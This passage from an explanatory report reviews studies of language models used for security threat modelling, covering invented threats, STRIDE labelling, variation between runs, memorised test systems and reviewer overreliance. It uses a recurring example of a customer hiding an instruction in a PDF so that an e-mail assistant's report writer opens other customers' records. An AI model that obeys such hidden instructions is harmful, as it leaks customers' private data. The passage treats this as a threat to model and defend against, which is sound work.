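A judge model may also make the same mistakes as the generator. The payments test used different models for the two jobs, but both came from OpenAI. *ThreatForest* (2026), on a tool that generates attack trees, acknowledges this risk for its own panel of language-model raters. When a judge from a different model family rated the same output, 97.6% of its graded ratings were within one level of the original ones. This test is lenient because a 3 and a 4 count as agreement. Models that have learned from much of the same security writing can also agree on a wrong rating.

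### Inventing threats

Crossman and colleagues had eight experts at JPMorgan Chase judge every threat that Auspex listed using GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model. Each expert reviewed the list for one of the bank's real systems, which they had already modelled by hand. Each list had 28 to 35 threats, for a total of 246. The experts called 85 of them false positives, so precision was 161 / 246, or 0.65.

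The experts also rated how realistic each threat was, and they considered 16 of the 85 false positives realistic. One possible explanation is that these attacks happen elsewhere but could not happen in that system, perhaps because of a safeguard that the diagram did not show. Auspex had only the diagram in this test, so it could not have taken such a safeguard into account.

The results varied by system too. Six of the eight experts found the threats mostly realistic. The clearest exception involved a shared platform, whereas Auspex was designed mainly for individual applications. The test can't show which threats Auspex missed, because the experts' own threat models differed too much in form to serve as reference lists.

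Every threat that gpt-5.3 listed in the payments test matched at least one in the catalogue, which suggests that it invented little. However, this is an easier standard than satisfying an expert who knows the system. *ThreatForest* did not measure how often its models invented threats or attack steps.

### Putting threats in the right category

Models also have to label the threats they find, and the reference labels used to grade them can be as doubtful as the models' own. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) gave Sonar, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the names of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE types applied. They tested each model with and without examples, and with and without internet access.

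In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that phones identify themselves to when they join. Every model classified this as spoofing in every condition. The answer key listed only information disclosure, because the researchers took the point of view of the user whose data the attacker obtains. But in STRIDE, pretending to be another part of a system is spoofing, so the models' answer is hard to call a mistake. The researchers say their key may not be the only correct one.

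The models' answers on eavesdropping are more worrying. They almost always labelled it only as information disclosure, while the answer key also listed spoofing and tampering, because an eavesdropper can use what they learn for further attacks. A model that leaves out later steps could list the hidden instruction in a customer's PDF but not the leaked record it leads to.

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, repeated the exercise with eight small open models in 52 configurations. One model was Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3.1 that Cisco had trained further on security texts. Extra training on security or telecommunications did not consistently help. Larger models usually did better, but not reliably enough for threat modelling. Some answers used labels outside the six types, contradicted their own explanations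 or were blank. These results matter most to a company that wants to run a small model on its own computers, and they provide little evidence about the largest models.

In the Auspex test, the experts could correct the labels but changed none for seven of the eight systems. The labels may have been good, but STRIDE's types overlap so much that complete agreement is surprising, and some experts may have accepted them without much thought.

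### Repeated runs

Teams of people produce different lists from the same material, and language models can do so too because they usually choose each token with some randomness. *Agentic Security* (2026), which is about tools that attack running systems to test them, reports that two customers repeated a scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. If a run involves L random choices, and each has at most a probability k of turning out the same way again, the probability that two runs are identical is at most

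k^L

With 500 choices and k = 0.99, that is about 0.7%. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering the model's temperature setting, but small differences still add up over hundreds of choices. *Agentic Security* recommends making some decisions without the model, for example by using a fixed table to assign severity.

Two runs can be equally useful if they describe the same threats in different words, but not if one misses a threat that the other lists. Aviv and colleagues ran STRIDE-GPT only once for each setup, so their comparison can't show whether the listed threats change between runs. They did repeat a related test with their scanner, which checks a payment system for threats from the catalogue. Two of the scanner's three layers use gpt-5.5, and they ran each of these two layers five times on each of 18 test cases, which gives 36 combinations of layer and case.

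| Result over five runs | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Found every time | 8 |
| Found in some runs | 4 |
| Never found | 24 |

So for 4 of the 12 combinations that produced a finding at all, whether the company saw the finding would have depended on which run it used. Many of the 24 consistent failures are unsurprising, because the layers check for different kinds of problem. But all three layers missed 4 of the 18 cases in every run, so a company that took agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy would have been wrong about those cases.

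*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found more variation when models searched website plug-ins for known flaws. No model gave consistent results across all three runs. Gemini came close, but for most of the others, finding a flaw was comparable to a coin flip. Listing threats to a design is a different task from finding flaws in code, so the amount of variation may differ.

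A company can run a tool several times and combine the lists, but the result depends on how it combines them. Suppose a valid but unusual threat appears in 30% of runs. With five independent runs, it has an 83% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.7^5), but only a 16% chance of appearing on three or more lists. A majority vote would usually delete it. It would also keep any invented threat that the model repeats in most runs. Pourhanifeh and colleagues used a similar rule, counting a STRIDE type if it appeared in at least five of ten runs. This kind of rule works better for choosing among six labels than for finding rare threats.

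### Test systems in the training data

A model may do well on a public test system because the answers were in its training data. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested agents built on Kimi and Claude against practice machines with solutions available online, such as Metasploitable 2. It concludes that testing on a public target can't rule out this problem, and that even a transcript of the attack can't show whether the model reasoned out a step or recalled it. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for threat modelling of cloud systems, also warns that many security tests may not distinguish memorisation from understanding.

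Memory could have helped the models more in some of these tests than in others. Adamov and colleagues used two public training applications, so it could have helped there. It is less likely to have helped in the payments test, because Google released that version of the protocol in April 2026, and the researchers wrote the catalogue themselves and kept its titles and terms out of the tool's input. gpt-5.3 may have seen discussions of an earlier version of the protocol, but it is very unlikely to have seen the answers. The bank's systems in the Auspex test were private.

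A company can check for recitation by changing one detail of the system's description. For the e-mail assistant, it could run the tool on the real design and on a version in which the report writer can open only the records of the customer who placed the order. If both lists contain the warning that the report writer can open any customer's file, the tool is repeating a common threat without checking whether it applies. Running each version several times would help distinguish this from chance.

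### Reviewing long lists

A model can easily lengthen a list, but someone still has to read it. If a tool produced 300 threats for the e-mail assistant and a reviewer needed five minutes for each, the review would take 25 hours, about as long as the newspaper teams spent on their entire analysis. In the payments test, a reader would have had to read 124 entries to find 32 different threats. Merging duplicates first would save much of that time.

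Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, point out that most evaluations measure precision and recall, which don't show whether an entry in a threat list is useful. They suggest that a useful entry identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters and fits the system in question. For a face-recognition system, ChatGPT listed attackers who repeatedly try different "feature vectors", the numbers that represent a face, and recommended limiting the number of attempts. They count this as mindless repetition of common security knowledge. For the same system, STRIDE-GPT listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a safeguard.

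For the e-mail assistant, the entry "an attacker could use prompt injection to access sensitive data" is valid but not very useful. A better entry would be "A customer can hide an instruction in a PDF, and the report writer can open every customer's records. The report writer should be able to open only the records of the customer who placed the order." An automatic scorer might give both entries full credit for identifying prompt injection.

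A second model could help with the review, but people may follow its advice too readily. In the pilot by Mbaka and Tuma, 41 students each judged 10 real and 10 bogus threats. Some could ask ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, and some had a data flow diagram. The table shows how many threats of each kind they accepted on average.

| Group | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) |
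|---|---|---|
| Model's advice and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Model's advice only | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 |

Students with the model's advice accepted about two more real threats than those without it, but also nearly three more bogus ones. The advice seems to have made them more willing to accept any threat, not better at telling real threats from bogus ones. With only about ten students in each group, chance could explain some of the differences. The answer key is also open to dispute on the GitHub threat it counts as bogus, because the threat's description didn't say whether the repository's owner had set rules to block the attack.

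Every student who asked the model accepted its first answer, and most of them knew little about security. A newer model would probably give better advice, but a reviewer who accepts its first answer will still pass on any remaining errors. Reviewers could instead record their own verdict before they see the model's answer, then spend their time on the entries where the two differ.
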